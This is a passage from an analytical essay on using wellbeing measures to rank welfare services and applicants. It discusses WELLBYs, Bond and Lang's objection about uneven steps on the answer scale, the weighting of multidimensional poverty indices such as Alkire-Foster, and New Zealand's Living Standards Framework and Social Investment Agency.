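Every other policy in the table costs the government money overall, so an official looking only for savings would fund none of them. When wellbeing is the objective, apprentices move up the ranking most, followed by people whom extra police would protect from crime. Secondary pupils also move up, because lessons on relationships, sex and health do very well. The service for people with severe mental illness loses money, but its benefits exceed its cost by 70% when judged by wellbeing. These people still rank well below apprentices.

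This ranking puts any service that pays for itself at the top, whether it transforms people's lives or only slightly improves them. That is sensible if the government can fund every such service, but the ratio cannot help an official choose between two services that both save money. It also describes the average client of each service, so it does not help a clinic decide which patient to see first. A background paper by MacLennan gives somewhat more detail, with separate estimates of government savings and WELLBYs for each type of child mental health problem.

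Layard and De Neve's chapter also ranks policies by the annual cost of having one fewer person in misery, which it defines as life satisfaction below 6. The cost is about £10,000 through treatment for depression and anxiety, £30,000 through help for unemployed people, £100,000 through better physical health and £180,000 through raising people above the poverty line. The chapter presents these as back-of-the-envelope figures. Cash ranks last partly because relatively few of the people in misery are poor. A welfare agency should be wary of that result, because it leaves out poor people who rate their life satisfaction at 6 or above.

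### Stretching the scale

Someone who answers 7 is presumably more satisfied than they would be at 6, but the question doesn't ensure that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 7 to 8. The WELLBY treats all one-point steps as equal. HM Treasury's listed assumptions include both this and that a one-point change means the same for everybody.

Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that without such assumptions, researchers can almost never tell which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose 100 people use service A, another 100 use service B, and all of them answer the question afterwards. Of A's clients, 40 answer 4 and 60 answer 8, while all of B's clients answer 6. The average is 6.4 for A and 6 for B, so A looks better.

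Now suppose that people who answer 4 are much worse off than that, and belong at 2 on a scale with equal steps. Everyone is still in the same order, but A's average is now 5.6 and B looks better. The ranking of A and B reverses when the step from 4 to 6 represents more than one and a half times as much wellbeing as the step from 6 to 8.

If people who give the same answer are equally satisfied, stretching the scale cannot reverse a comparison in which A has at least as large a share of clients as B above every point. Bond and Lang do not make that assumption, since two people who both answer 8 may not be equally satisfied. They call the conditions for a secure ranking "strong and unlikely to be ever satisfied".

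Many researchers instead use a model called an ordered probit, which assumes that satisfaction follows a bell curve in each group and estimates its average and spread from the answers. Bond and Lang show that this doesn't solve the problem. Let group A have the higher average, μ_A, and also the larger variance, σ_A². Replace each person's satisfaction h with −e^(−ch), which keeps everyone in order but stretches the bottom of the scale. The averages then swap places whenever

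c > 2(μ_A − μ_B) ÷ (σ_A² − σ_B²).

For example, if A's average is 0.2 higher than B's and the variances are 1.4 for A and 1 for B, any c above 1 reverses the ranking. If A has the smaller variance, stretching the top of the scale reverses it instead. A reversal is impossible only when the variances are exactly equal.

Bond and Lang re-examined nine areas of happiness research, including marriage, children and disability, in an appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018). In their 2016 draft, they conclude that a moderately skewed distribution is enough to reverse many surprising results.

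### Replies to Bond and Lang

One reply is to compare medians. Stretching the scale changes the average but not who is in the middle, so service A's median client is better off than service B's however uneven the steps are. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes ranking groups this way. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) adds that a bell curve has the same mean and median, so researchers can keep many earlier estimates and read them as medians.

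Many academic findings hold up when researchers compare medians, but medians aren't much use to an agency that helps people in trouble. Service A's median would still be 8 if its 40 least satisfied clients had all answered 0. Medians also don't add up across people, so an agency can't use them to count WELLBYs.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from surveys in three countries that followed the same people over time. The lower people rated their feelings, the more likely they were to later leave their neighbourhood, partner or job, or to go to hospital. The relationship was close to a straight line, and a single rating of feelings predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts.

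People would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern if they used the scale haphazardly. The straight line is weaker evidence that the steps on the scale are equal. Steps near the bottom could represent larger changes in feeling, and the line could still be straight if people's willingness to leave a job rose more slowly as their misery deepened.

Another approach is to measure how much stretching a reversal requires. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) scores each possible stretching of the scale from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for the most uneven steps possible. It then looks for the smallest score that would reverse the direction of a finding or make it statistically insignificant. Readers can then judge whether a possible reversal is also plausible. In the bell-curve example above, with c at 1, each step down the scale must count about 2.7 times as much as the step above it, so the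 bottom step of four counts about 20 times as much as the top one. Anyone who relies on that reversal should explain why people would use the scale so unevenly.

But an agency comparing services needs to know the relative sizes of their effects as well as the direction, and modest stretching can change those relative sizes considerably. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses American survey data from 2008 to 2017 to convert effects on satisfaction into equivalent amounts of income. With an unevenness score of 0.2, which the paper considers plausible, one of these amounts could be anywhere from about $186,000 to $312,000 a year. A ranking of policies by wellbeing per pound could therefore be quite reliable for comparing apprenticeships, with a ratio of 14, to the winter fuel allowance, with a ratio of 1, but provide very little evidence on whether a ratio of 1.7 is better than one of 1.5.

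Beliefs about the scale can also have the same effect as welfare weights. An official who believes that the bottom of the scale is compressed will give more credit for raising someone from 3 to 4 than from 7 to 8. An official who believes the steps are equal but wants to favour the least satisfied will do the same. The two may produce the same list and never discover that they disagree about whether the steps are equal.

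Bond and Lang would rather not use a single score. In an interview with Medical Xpress (2019), Lang suggested tracking indicators such as suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage. Bond thought several measures were better than one, though he could see why people find a summary score tempting.

### Whether a seven means the same to everyone

Even if each person treats the steps between numbers as equal, people may use the scale differently. Some avoid its ends and others readily give a 10, so two people who feel the same could give answers two points apart.

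In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how people differ in their use of rating scales. They gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions, which ask everyone to rate the same thing. If one person's ratings are consistently higher than another's, the difference must come from how they use the scale. They found substantial differences in scale use, which were related to demographic characteristics. Adjusting for these differences changed the results of some standard analyses of wellbeing but not others.

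The link between scale use and demographics is worrying for a public agency because it could bias who gets help, whereas random variation would only add noise. If older people or one ethnic group tend to give higher numbers for the same feelings, an agency that puts low scores first will systematically pass over those groups, much as the American hospital passed over Black patients when it used a cost score. Online workers are not a representative sample, so their answers can't be used to estimate how large the problem would be among welfare clients.

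Comparing the answers of disabled and non-disabled people raises a similar difficulty. In their 2016 draft, Bond and Lang test two common assumptions together: that happiness follows a bell curve, and that both groups translate their feelings into answers in the same way. They reject the combination. The test doesn't show which assumption is wrong, but an agency that compared the groups' answers would be relying on the second.

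Asking calibration questions alongside the life satisfaction question could reduce the problem. But each applicant would have to answer more questions, and the correction would be rough for any one person.

### Contentment in hardship

HM Treasury cites evidence that people adapt at least partly to promotion, divorce, needing regular medical treatment, and higher incomes once their basic needs are met. They do not seem to adapt to unemployment, noise or unpleasant working conditions, and the benefits of therapy for mild to moderate depression last.

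A ranking by life satisfaction would reflect this pattern. Someone who had lost a job might get priority over someone who had needed regular hospital treatment for years, and among people with equally poor housing, those who had stopped minding it would get the lowest priority. The economist Amartya Sen made a well-known version of this objection in the 1980s. He argued that people deprived for a long time may learn to want little and take pleasure in small mercies. An agency that trusts their answers will conclude that they need little.

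In the New Zealand survey of benefit recipients, nearly half of those with children were in material deprivation, but few reported low life satisfaction. Having children may have made up for much of the hardship. The parents may also have had low expectations, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Defenders of the measure can reply that wellbeing is about how people feel, and that officials should hesitate before telling someone who is content that their life is going badly. This reply is strong when people have come to feel better, but it fails if they feel as bad as before and now call it a 6 because they have forgotten what an 8 was like. In its guidance, HM Treasury asks analysts to account for how long an effect lasts. This prevents them from crediting a service with gains that fade, but the guidance doesn't help them determine which kind of adaptation has taken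 place.

The objection also applies to ranking people by expected gain. People who have adapted to a damp flat may report only a small improvement after moving to a dry one, so the agency would put them last for housing. A planner who thinks a dry home matters even for people who no longer notice the damp needs to measure housing separately.

### Groups and individuals

Most research on life satisfaction compares groups, where many of these problems are less serious. Suppose mood and careless answering add a random error to everyone's score, with a standard deviation of one point. Averaging the scores of 400 people shrinks the standard deviation of the error to 0.05 points. But if an agency compares two people whose true satisfaction differs by a full point, it will put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

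Differences in how people use the scale also tend to cancel out in a randomised trial. Both groups will contain similar numbers of people who avoid the extremes, so the difference between the averages still reflects the service. These differences do not cancel out when an agency compares one applicant with another. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022), which examines what ordinary regressions on such answers can establish, remarks that comparing the happiness of specific pairs of people is rarely the goal of analysis. Allocation algorithms are an exception because their goal is to compare individual applicants.

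A measure can therefore have good construct validity for deciding which services to fund but poor validity for deciding who gets the next place in one. Almost all the evidence for the WELLBY concerns the first use, so it gives little support for the second.

### Predicting the answers of people nobody has asked

A more basic obstacle for an agency that wants to rank its whole caseload is that it doesn't have people's answers to the wellbeing question. The Centre for Economic Performance's *Targeting policy at wellbeing* lists an estimate that nearly 7 million people in the UK, about 13% of those aged 16 and over, live below a "Happiness Poverty Line". But the national survey reaches only about one adult in 180 each year and leaves out care homes and prisons.

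The agency could train a model on people who did answer and use it to predict everyone else's satisfaction from their records. But life satisfaction is hard to predict. In Layard and De Neve's chapter, physical and mental health, unemployment, quality of work, having a partner, income and education together account for only about 10% of the variation in life satisfaction among British adults. Mental health contributes most, and a benefits agency may know little about it. HM Treasury reports that between a third and a half of the variation in wellbeing seems to be fixed, presumably by people's genes, which no agency has on record.

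In *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) tested whether machine learning could predict wellbeing better than standard regression, using answers from more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Machine learning did better, but only slightly. Giving both methods far more information about each person roughly doubled their predictive power. Most of that information came from the surveys, so an agency would have to collect it.

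The bell-curve model used earlier for German jobseekers shows roughly what these figures mean for allocating places. Suppose an agency wants to reach the least satisfied 13% of people and has places for 13%. If its model explains 10% of the variation in satisfaction, the agency will find about 26% of the target group. If more data doubled the explained variation to 20%, it would find about 33%. A lottery would find 13%, so either result is at least twice as good, but most places would still go to people outside the target group.

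These calculations concern how satisfied people are now. To predict how much a service would raise someone's satisfaction, the agency would also need a trial that includes the wellbeing question, and HM Treasury notes that few such trials exist. The agency can forecast costs using only its own records.

### When answers decide who gets help

Asking every applicant directly would avoid the need to predict, but it would give people a reason to change their answers. HM Treasury recommends life satisfaction partly for cases where people might answer other surveys strategically. If an agency asks how much residents would pay for a park, those who want the park can exaggerate. One reason to trust answers to a general question about people's lives in a national survey is that respondents have nothing to gain by lying. Applicants would have something to gain if an agency used the same question to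 allocate places.

Even a little dishonesty could do harm. Suppose an agency has 100 places and serves everyone who answers 3 or below. If everyone were honest, 100 applicants would qualify and another 300 would answer 5. If a third of those 300 say 3 instead, 200 people qualify for the 100 places. If a lottery decides among them, about half of the people the agency meant to help miss out. People who are too proud to give a low number, or who have no adviser to tell them what the answer is used for, are among the most likely to miss out.

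The agency can't check the answers, because there is no record of how satisfied someone really is. It could compare each answer with a prediction from that person's records, but the predictions are so weak that it would end up suspecting many honest people. Calibration questions wouldn't help either, since applicants could answer those truthfully and still lie about how satisfied they are.

Keeping the survey separate from the queue would be safer. A statistics office could ask a confidential sample of clients about their lives and use the answers to train a model, which the agency would then apply to everyone's records. Each respondent's answers would barely affect their own place in the queue, so respondents would have little reason to lie. But the agency would again find only a quarter or a third of the people it was looking for.

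The same separation matters after the service has ended. Clients who fear losing support may say they are still unhappy, while those who like their caseworker may say everything is much better. Both tendencies are likely to affect the result if the caseworker asks the question, and managers who are judged on the answers have a reason to encourage positive ones.

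## Multidimensional wellbeing indices: how the weights decide who comes first

An agency that cannot rely on applicants' ratings of their own lives can look at their circumstances instead. It may already know whether someone has a low income or a serious illness, and it can check much of this against records. But to combine these facts into a multidimensional index, someone in government has to decide how much each one counts.

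### From separate facts to one score

*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages in building an index: choosing indicators, converting them to a common scale, giving each one a weight and combining them. The review concerns indices for whole countries, but an index for individuals needs the same stages.

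Changing an indicator's scale can have the same effect as changing its weight. Suppose an agency scores income from 0 for the poorest applicant to 1 for the richest, and incomes run from $300 to $1,300 a week. Someone on $800 scores 0.5. If an applicant on $2,300 joins the list, that score drops to 0.25. Income differences among the original applicants now count half as much, as if the agency had halved the weight on income. The agency can avoid this by fixing the end points of the scale.

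The formula in the last stage determines whether strength in one area can offset weakness in another. A common family of formulas is

score = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p).

Each x is a scaled score, the weights w add up to 1, and p controls how much a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. When p is 1, the index is an ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which the United Nations uses for its Human Development Index. At very large negative values of p, only the lowest score matters. Two invented people illustrate the difference, with equal weights on health and income.

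| | Health | Income | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the agency serves the lowest total first, S and T tie under the average, while T comes first under the other two formulas. Suppose T's income score then falls from 0.10 to 0.09. To keep T's total the same, its health score would have to rise by 0.01 under the average, but from 0.90 to 1.00 under the geometric mean.

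da Silva Vieira and colleagues want an index to limit this kind of offsetting, because theories of human need hold that money cannot fully make up for poor health or isolation. They acknowledge that this is a value judgement that other people may reject.

They also compared 17 methods on data for ten invented countries. Switching between the average and the lowest score, which are opposite extremes, moved no country by more than two places. A shift that small matters less in a league table than in a queue, where it can decide whether someone gets help. The formula also matters more for people like T than for most of the invented countries, which had fairly even scores.

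### Counting what people lack

Alkire and Foster (2008), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, proposed a method that classifies people without averaging their scores. It has four steps:

1. Set a cut-off for each area of life, such as a minimum income. Anyone below it is deprived in that area.
2. Give each area a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Add up the weights of the areas in which a person is deprived.
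4. Count the person as poor if the total reaches a second cut-off, called k.

In symbols, person i is poor if

Σ wⱼdᵢⱼ ≥ k, summed over the areas j,

where dᵢⱼ is 1 if the person is deprived in area j and 0 otherwise.

The second cut-off, k, greatly affects how many people count as poor. If k is no higher than the smallest weight, any one deprivation is enough, and if k is 1, a person must be deprived in every area. *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2011) cites a study that applied both rules to ten indicators in India. The first rule classed 97% of the population as poor and the second 0.1%, so neither is much use for choosing whom to help.

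The weights matter too, even when k stays the same. Suppose an agency uses four areas and offers a service to anyone who scores at least 0.4. P lacks income and housing, Q lacks health and social contact, and R lacks only health. The table gives their scores under three sets of weights, with qualifying scores in bold.

| | Equal weights: 0.25 each | Income 0.4, housing 0.3, health 0.2, contact 0.1 | Income 0.2, housing 0.1, health 0.45, contact 0.25 |
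|---|---|---|---|
| P | **0.50** | **0.70** | 0.30 |
| Q | **0.50** | 0.30 | **0.70** |
| R | 0.25 | 0.20 | **0.45** |

Equal weights select P and Q, the second set selects P alone, and the third selects Q and R, even though everyone's circumstances are the same in all three columns. An official who thinks of services mainly as relief from poverty could defend the second set, and a health official could defend the third.

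The example also shows why a stable national figure can hide large changes for individuals. Two of the three people qualify as poor under the first set of weights and two under the third, so the poverty rate is the same, but R has replaced P. Alkire and Foster multiply the poverty rate by the average score of those who qualify, so their measure also rises when poor people are deprived in more areas. It is 0.33 for the first set and 0.38 for the third, but readers cannot tell from either number who started or stopped qualifying.

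Unlike averaging life satisfaction scores, counting isn't affected by uneven steps on the answer scale, so Bond and Lang's objection to comparing average happiness doesn't apply. If an agency counts anyone who reports worse than "fair" health as deprived, the same people qualify whatever the distances between the answers. Counting also works with the yes-or-no facts that agencies tend to hold.

Counting ignores how badly off someone is within an area. With equal weights, Q qualifies and R does not, even if R is in constant pain and Q's health is barely below the cut-off. Alkire and Foster offer two further measures that include the depth of each deprivation, but these come after the step that decides who is poor, so they can change a country's poverty figure without making R eligible.

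How far someone is below the cut-off also matters if the agency wants to know how much a service helped. Raising someone's income from far below the cut-off to just below it doesn't change their score, while a few extra dollars can raise the score a lot for someone who is already close. Managers judged by this score would have a reason to look for clients just below the cut-off.

The method also scores every combination of problems by adding their weights. Permanyer and Riffe, in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*, object that it cannot reflect how deprivations interact. Illness may be much harder to bear for someone who lives alone and sees nobody, but Q's score is just the weight on health plus the weight on contact.

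### Ravallion's objection and the replies

The best-known dispute over weights concerns the Multidimensional Poverty Index, which Oxford researchers and the United Nations Development Programme launched in 2010. It applies the counting method to 104 developing countries. Health, education and living standards each get a third of the weight. Child mortality is one of two health indicators, so it has a weight of one-sixth. Each of the six living-standards indicators, such as the type of floor or cooking fuel, has a weight of one-eighteenth.

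Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, pointed out that these weights treat the death of a child as equivalent to having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning almost no household goods. Those three living-standards indicators together carry a weight of one-sixth, the same as child mortality. *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index* (Ravallion, 2010) objects both that few people would accept this trade-off if they saw it and that the index hides it from them.

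Economists face an easier problem when they measure consumption. They can add rice to rent because both have prices, which under certain conditions show how much buyers value one relative to the other. A child's death has no price, and neither does a missed year of schooling for the family. In *Mashup indices of development*, Ravallion uses "mashup" for indices whose designers have little theory to guide them and are free to set most of the parts. According to the Center for Global Development's summary, Ravallion thought it would be better either to use prices, or estimates of what prices would be, or to give governments several separate measures of poverty.

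Alkire (2010), in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index defends her new*, replied the next day that anyone can break the index down into its parts. Alkire and Foster later gave the example of the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Both had an overall score of 0.39, but poor nutrition accounted for 22% of the score in Madhya Pradesh and 7% in the Congo. A government that looked at the parts would choose different services for the two places. An agency could also break down an individual's score and tell P exactly which problems counted and by how much, which few agencies can do with a statistical forecast.

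The more important reply is that separate measures don't show whether the same people are deprived in several areas of life at once. Suppose two villages have four people each, and we measure four areas. In the first village, one person is deprived in all four areas and everyone else is fine. In the second, each person is deprived in a different area. Separate measures would report a 25% deprivation rate in every area in both villages, so they wouldn't reveal that someone in the first is in desperate trouble. Alkire and Foster want a measure of poverty to identify that person.

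They also point out that economists already tolerate strange trade-offs in simpler measures. An ordinary poverty rate falls if one poor person rises just above the line while another poor person loses almost everything. Statisticians still publish it because people understand it. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't justify any particular set of weights.

Ravallion's preference for separate measures makes sense for monitoring a country, where ministers can look at health and housing side by side. It doesn't help an agency that has one place left and must choose between P and Q. However the agency chooses, it implies a judgement about how much housing matters relative to health. The case for Ravallion's other demand, that governments state such judgements openly, seems even stronger here, because the person who loses out has a direct interest in them.

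Alkire, Santos and colleagues (2010), who defend the poverty index, found in *Is the Multidimensional Poverty Index Robust to Different Weights?* that its rankings held up under a range of plausible changes in weights. This removes much of the worry about comparing countries, but it provides little evidence about individuals, because a country's total can stay almost the same while the people counted in it change, as they did when R replaced P.

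### Where the weights can come from

Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, sort the ways of setting weights into three classes.

| Class | Possible sources of the weights |
|---|---|
| Data-driven | How common each problem is; statistical patterns in the data; whichever weights suit each person or country best |
| Normative | Equal or arbitrary weights; expert opinion; prices |
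| Hybrid | What people say matters to them; how much each area affects their happiness |

The objection to data-driven weights, which look the most objective, goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. Even if housing varies more than health among an agency's applicants, that doesn't mean housing matters more.

In the comparison of invented countries, two weighting methods gave the top score to a country with the worst record on some indicators. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the pattern explaining most of the variation, gave the environmental indicators negative weights because countries with good social scores tended to have bad environmental ones. The country with the worst environmental record therefore came first. "Benefit of the doubt" weighting gives each country the weights that make its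 own score as high as possible. The country with the worst health, education and income shared the top score because it could put all the weight on the environment. Designers can limit this by setting minimum weights. Without these, the method would be useless for P, Q and R, because each could get a score of 1 by putting all the weight on something they lack.

Normative weights avoid Hume's problem but raise the question of whose values to use. People disagree about what makes a life good, so using any single set of weights means judging some people by standards they do not share. Decancq and Lugo call this a form of paternalism. Equal weights are paternalistic too, since the view that health and housing matter equally is as open to dispute as any other.

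The hybrid methods use people's own views to set the weights. An agency can ask clients what matters to them, or it can weight each area by how strongly it is related to life satisfaction. Using life satisfaction brings back the problems with satisfaction surveys, and it measures association, which may differ from importance. Researchers can also infer weights from past allocations, as they did with the Mexican cash programme, but those weights describe what a policy did and may themselves need changing.

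The weights only partly determine how an index trades one good against another. For the family of formulas above, Decancq and Lugo show that the amount of one good needed to make up for a small loss of another is the product of three factors: the ratio of the weights, the steepness of the two scales, and how much of each good the person already has. When p is 1, the third factor drops out.

In an old version of the Human Development Index, an extra year of life expectancy was worth nearly $7,000 of income per person in Belgium but only about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire, according to *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation* (Decancq and Lugo, 2008). The income scale alone caused this difference. A year of life added the same amount to either country's score, but the designers had put income on a logarithmic scale, so an extra dollar added far less in a rich country.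 The scale has a sensible rationale, but it implies a price that would shock many people, which supports Ravallion's case for publishing such prices.

An agency may not need exact weights. Q lacks everything that R lacks and also lacks social contact, so Q scores higher than R under any positive weights. P scores higher than Q whenever income and housing together have more than half the weight. People who disagree about the weights can still agree that Q should come before R, and their dispute about P and Q may come down to whether income and housing should have more than half the weight. Decancq and Lugo describe this approach, in which the designer accepts a range of weights and ranks one person above another only if that order holds across the whole range. Some pairs remain unranked, and the agency would need another way to choose between them, such as a lottery.

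Allowing a wider range of weights can let more places rank first. In a 1987 study of quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas, which Decancq and Lugo cite, 134 areas could come first under some choice of weights.

Alkire and Foster favour setting the weights through repeated public deliberation where possible, or through a technical committee that draws on such consultations, a national plan or a constitution. They add that an index designed for one purpose may be wrong for another, and that the weights in the international poverty index were never meant for every use.

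### Overlap and missing records

With equal weights, a person's score depends on how the designer divides life into areas. Suppose the agency replaces its housing question with separate ones about damp, cold and crowding, and P has all three problems. With six equal weights, P's score rises from 0.5 to 0.67, while Q's falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Q no longer qualifies, even though only the questionnaire has changed.

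The international poverty index gives each broad category a fixed share of the weight and divides that share among its indicators, so adding indicators to a category doesn't increase its weight. But a designer still has to decide which indicators overlap. Low income and damp housing often go together, yet each may be a problem in its own right. da Silva Vieira and colleagues distinguish indicators that make up wellbeing from those that are merely signs of the same underlying condition. Correlation alone cannot show which kind they are. Removing an indicator that makes up wellbeing changes what the index measures. Three questions about damp, however, are probably signs of one problem, so counting them separately would exaggerate it.

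Missing records cause a similar problem. Alkire and Foster's method requires linked data on each person, usually from a single survey. Ravallion thinks this is a serious handicap for poverty statistics, because better data on each dimension often exist in different surveys. An agency that ranks individuals needs linked data anyway, since it cannot combine one applicant's health with another's housing.

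Suppose the agency has no records of social contact. With equal weights, Q scores 0.25 if the agency assumes there is no problem in that area, and 0.33 if it spreads the missing weight across the other three areas in proportion to their weights. Q no longer qualifies in either case. With the weights that favour health, spreading the missing weight raises P's score from 0.3 to 0.4, so P now qualifies along with Q and R.

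A benefits agency probably has good records of income and almost none of loneliness. An index built from these records will lean towards financial hardship whatever weights the agency publishes. Cost is an attractive target for the same reason, because the data is already available.

### New Zealand's two frameworks

New Zealand's Treasury has measured wellbeing in many areas without combining them into one score. Its Living Standards Framework lists what makes life go well, now and in future. The Treasury's *Treasury releases Living Standards Framework Dashboard* announced the first online version of the figures. They covered 12 areas of current wellbeing, such as health, housing and safety, and four kinds of capital that support future wellbeing (natural, human, social, and financial and physical). According to What Works Wellbeing, the aim was to assess the expected benefits of policies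 as rigorously as their fiscal costs.

The Treasury's areas of current wellbeing came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. This makes international comparison easier but raises doubts about whether the areas suit Māori, New Zealand's Indigenous people. The Treasury therefore also uses He Ara Waiora, a framework for understanding a Māori perspective on wellbeing. *The Treasury's approach to reporting New Zealand's well-being*, by the Office of the Auditor-General, explains that using both reflects the lack of a single agreed way of thinking about wellbeing.

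OECD's *New Zealand's Living Standards Framework and He Ara Waiora Framework* describes He Ara Waiora as holistic and concerned with several generations. He Ara Waiora covers both the ends that matter in Māori ideas of a good life and the means, or tikanga, which are the values and principles that help people reach those ends. An index can perhaps record some of the ends, but the means are harder to include because they concern how people act towards one another. If officials ignored a family's views when designing a service, no indicator of the family's income or health would capture that.

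The Treasury has added some cultural measures to its own framework. *Wellbeing measurement and budgeting* (Cook and Lötter, 2023) lists dashboard indicators that include Māori people's connection to marae, which are communal meeting places, and the number of speakers of the Māori language. These measures work well enough in a national report, but in an index for individuals it would be hard to decide how to treat people to whom they don't apply.

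Suppose the agency adds connection to a marae as a fifth area and gives each area a weight of 0.2. If R is Māori and has lost that connection, R scores 0.4 and qualifies. If R is not Māori and the agency leaves the question out, the other four areas have a weight of 0.25 each, so R scores 0.25 and does not qualify, despite having the same illness. Someone who thinks cultural loss is a serious harm may find this difference right, particularly if the service can help to repair the loss. Leaving the indicator out would also be a choice, because it gives the loss a weight of zero.

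The unit is also a problem. The international poverty index combines facts about everyone in a household, but a whānau, or extended family, may live in several homes and share money and care between them. An index could miss support that crosses from one home to another, or count the same family's trouble several times. The Treasury can leave these questions open because it publishes separate indicators. OECD's *New Zealand's Living Standards Framework* notes that the framework is not comprehensive and that the Treasury intends people to use it alongside others.

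### The wellbeing budgets

The Labour-led government that took office in 2017 used the dashboard to prepare its first wellbeing budget, in 2019. The figures could show that women were doing badly on safety and Pacific families on housing, but Victoria University of Wellington's *Living Standards Framework dashboard* (2018) notes that the framework had no method for deciding which to fund.

The Treasury's analysis produced a list of 12 possible priorities, which the government reduced to five after extensive expert consultation. The five were a low-emissions economy, opportunities in a digital age, Māori and Pacific incomes and skills, child poverty and family violence, and mental wellbeing, especially among people under 24.

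This procedure avoids the false precision of a formula, but it leaves no weights for an outsider to test. A critic could ask why mental health was on the list and loneliness among older people was not, but could not calculate how much worse loneliness would have to become to displace something else. That may be acceptable for a budget, where ministers have to defend their priorities in Parliament. The procedure would be little help to a case manager who had to compare two clients.

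The Treasury revised the framework in 2021. By then, Parliament had made regular wellbeing reports a legal requirement, and Scoop's *A New Treasury Paper And Dashboard Reveal Wellbeing Trends In New Zealand* reports that the Treasury was due to publish the first, *Te Tai Waiora*, in November 2022. The Office of the Auditor-General, in *Realising the objectives of Te Tai Waiora*, expects the report to inform policy and investment priorities, including through the budget. Labour lost office in 2023, and Tukaki (2026) writes in *Beyond the Bottom Line* that wellbeing has since disappeared from the budget.

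### From social wellbeing back to social investment

One government agency changed its name twice over the same period. According to RNZ's *Social Investment* (2024), Bill English set up the Social Investment Agency in 2017, and the Labour-led government renamed it the Social Wellbeing Agency in 2020. The next government restored the old name in July 2024 and made the organisation a central agency, so it can advise ministers on the whole system of government departments.

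English's original case for social investment relied heavily on cost. In a 2015 lecture quoted by RNZ, he said that about 600 five-year-olds a year would cost taxpayers an average of $320,000 each by age 35, and that officials could identify the group at age five. The economist Arthur Grimes told RNZ that this approach had looked at how to save the government money in the future, a much narrower focus than what was good for society as a whole.

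The New Zealand Government's *Social Wellbeing Agency (SWA)* sets out a broader purpose for the agency, which was to use many measures of wellbeing, draw on people's experiences as well as official records, and treat people as members of families and communities. The agency was also meant to find the best of the possible interventions, but its six principles include no method for comparing a gain in one area with a gain in another.

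The restored agency kept its predecessor's functions, including work on improving wellbeing, and added new ones, such as setting standards for other departments and reviewing what social spending achieves. The Social Investment Agency's *Strategic Intentions 2024/25* (2024) commits it to moving resources to where "impact and value is highest", particularly for the most vulnerable. "Impact" suggests treatment effects, a real change from ranking people by forecast cost. Mentioning the most vulnerable adds a concern for need, but the document gives no welfare weight, so it does not settle who should come first when the people in greatest need would gain less than others.

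The agency also runs the Social Investment Fund. The Social Investment Agency's *Our Impact 2024-25* (2026) puts the programme at more than $290 million over four years, of which $190 million is new money and about $100 million comes from combining existing contracts. The programme measures outcomes in health, safety, housing, education and employment, which is much broader than benefit spending but does not include life satisfaction.

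The Fund has no common score for these outcomes. Providers agree on outcomes in their contracts, and the agency plans to make payments depend wholly or partly on whether they achieve them. These payments can act as weights. If a contract paid $2,000 for each child who returned to school and $1,000 for each family that found a stable home, the provider would have a financial reason to treat the first outcome as twice as valuable as the second. If the contracts were public, these payments would closely resemble the prices Ravallion wanted governments to state openly.

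### Budgets, reports and queues

The official accounts of the Treasury's frameworks, the two versions of the agency and the Fund do not describe any wellbeing index that ranked individual New Zealanders for a service. The documented uses are in budgets, national reports, advice to ministers and programme reviews. The Ministry of Social Development ranked clients each week using forecast benefit cost and predicted independence from support. An unpublished wellbeing index may have existed, but there is no sign of one in the public record.

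The data also make it difficult to rank individuals. New Zealand's best linked records are in the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a research database from which officials have removed names and other identifying details. Analysts can use it to learn which groups have several problems at once, but a case manager cannot look up a client in it. To rank applicants, an agency would need to hold the same facts in its own files.

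Other governments have ranked people by composite scores, as Mexico did for its cash programme and Allegheny County does for housing. Neither score fully measures wellbeing, but both show that officials can use a weighted index to decide who gets help first.

The Social Investment Fund comes closest to this in New Zealand, but it uses groups instead of a score. Its priority groups are children who have, or recently had, a parent in prison, children whose parents had been in state care, and children who were suspended or stood down from school at age 12 or younger. A child qualifies by belonging to any one group, which corresponds to Alkire and Foster's rule that a single deprivation is enough, although having a parent in prison is more a warning sign of later trouble than a direct measure of a child's wellbeing.

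The rule is easy to understand, but it gives a child in all three groups no more priority than a child in one. About 100,000 children qualify, but the seven services in the Fund's first round have room for roughly 1,620 a year. The agency's summary includes no ranking of eligible children, so who gets a place probably depends largely on where a child lives and which provider won a contract there.
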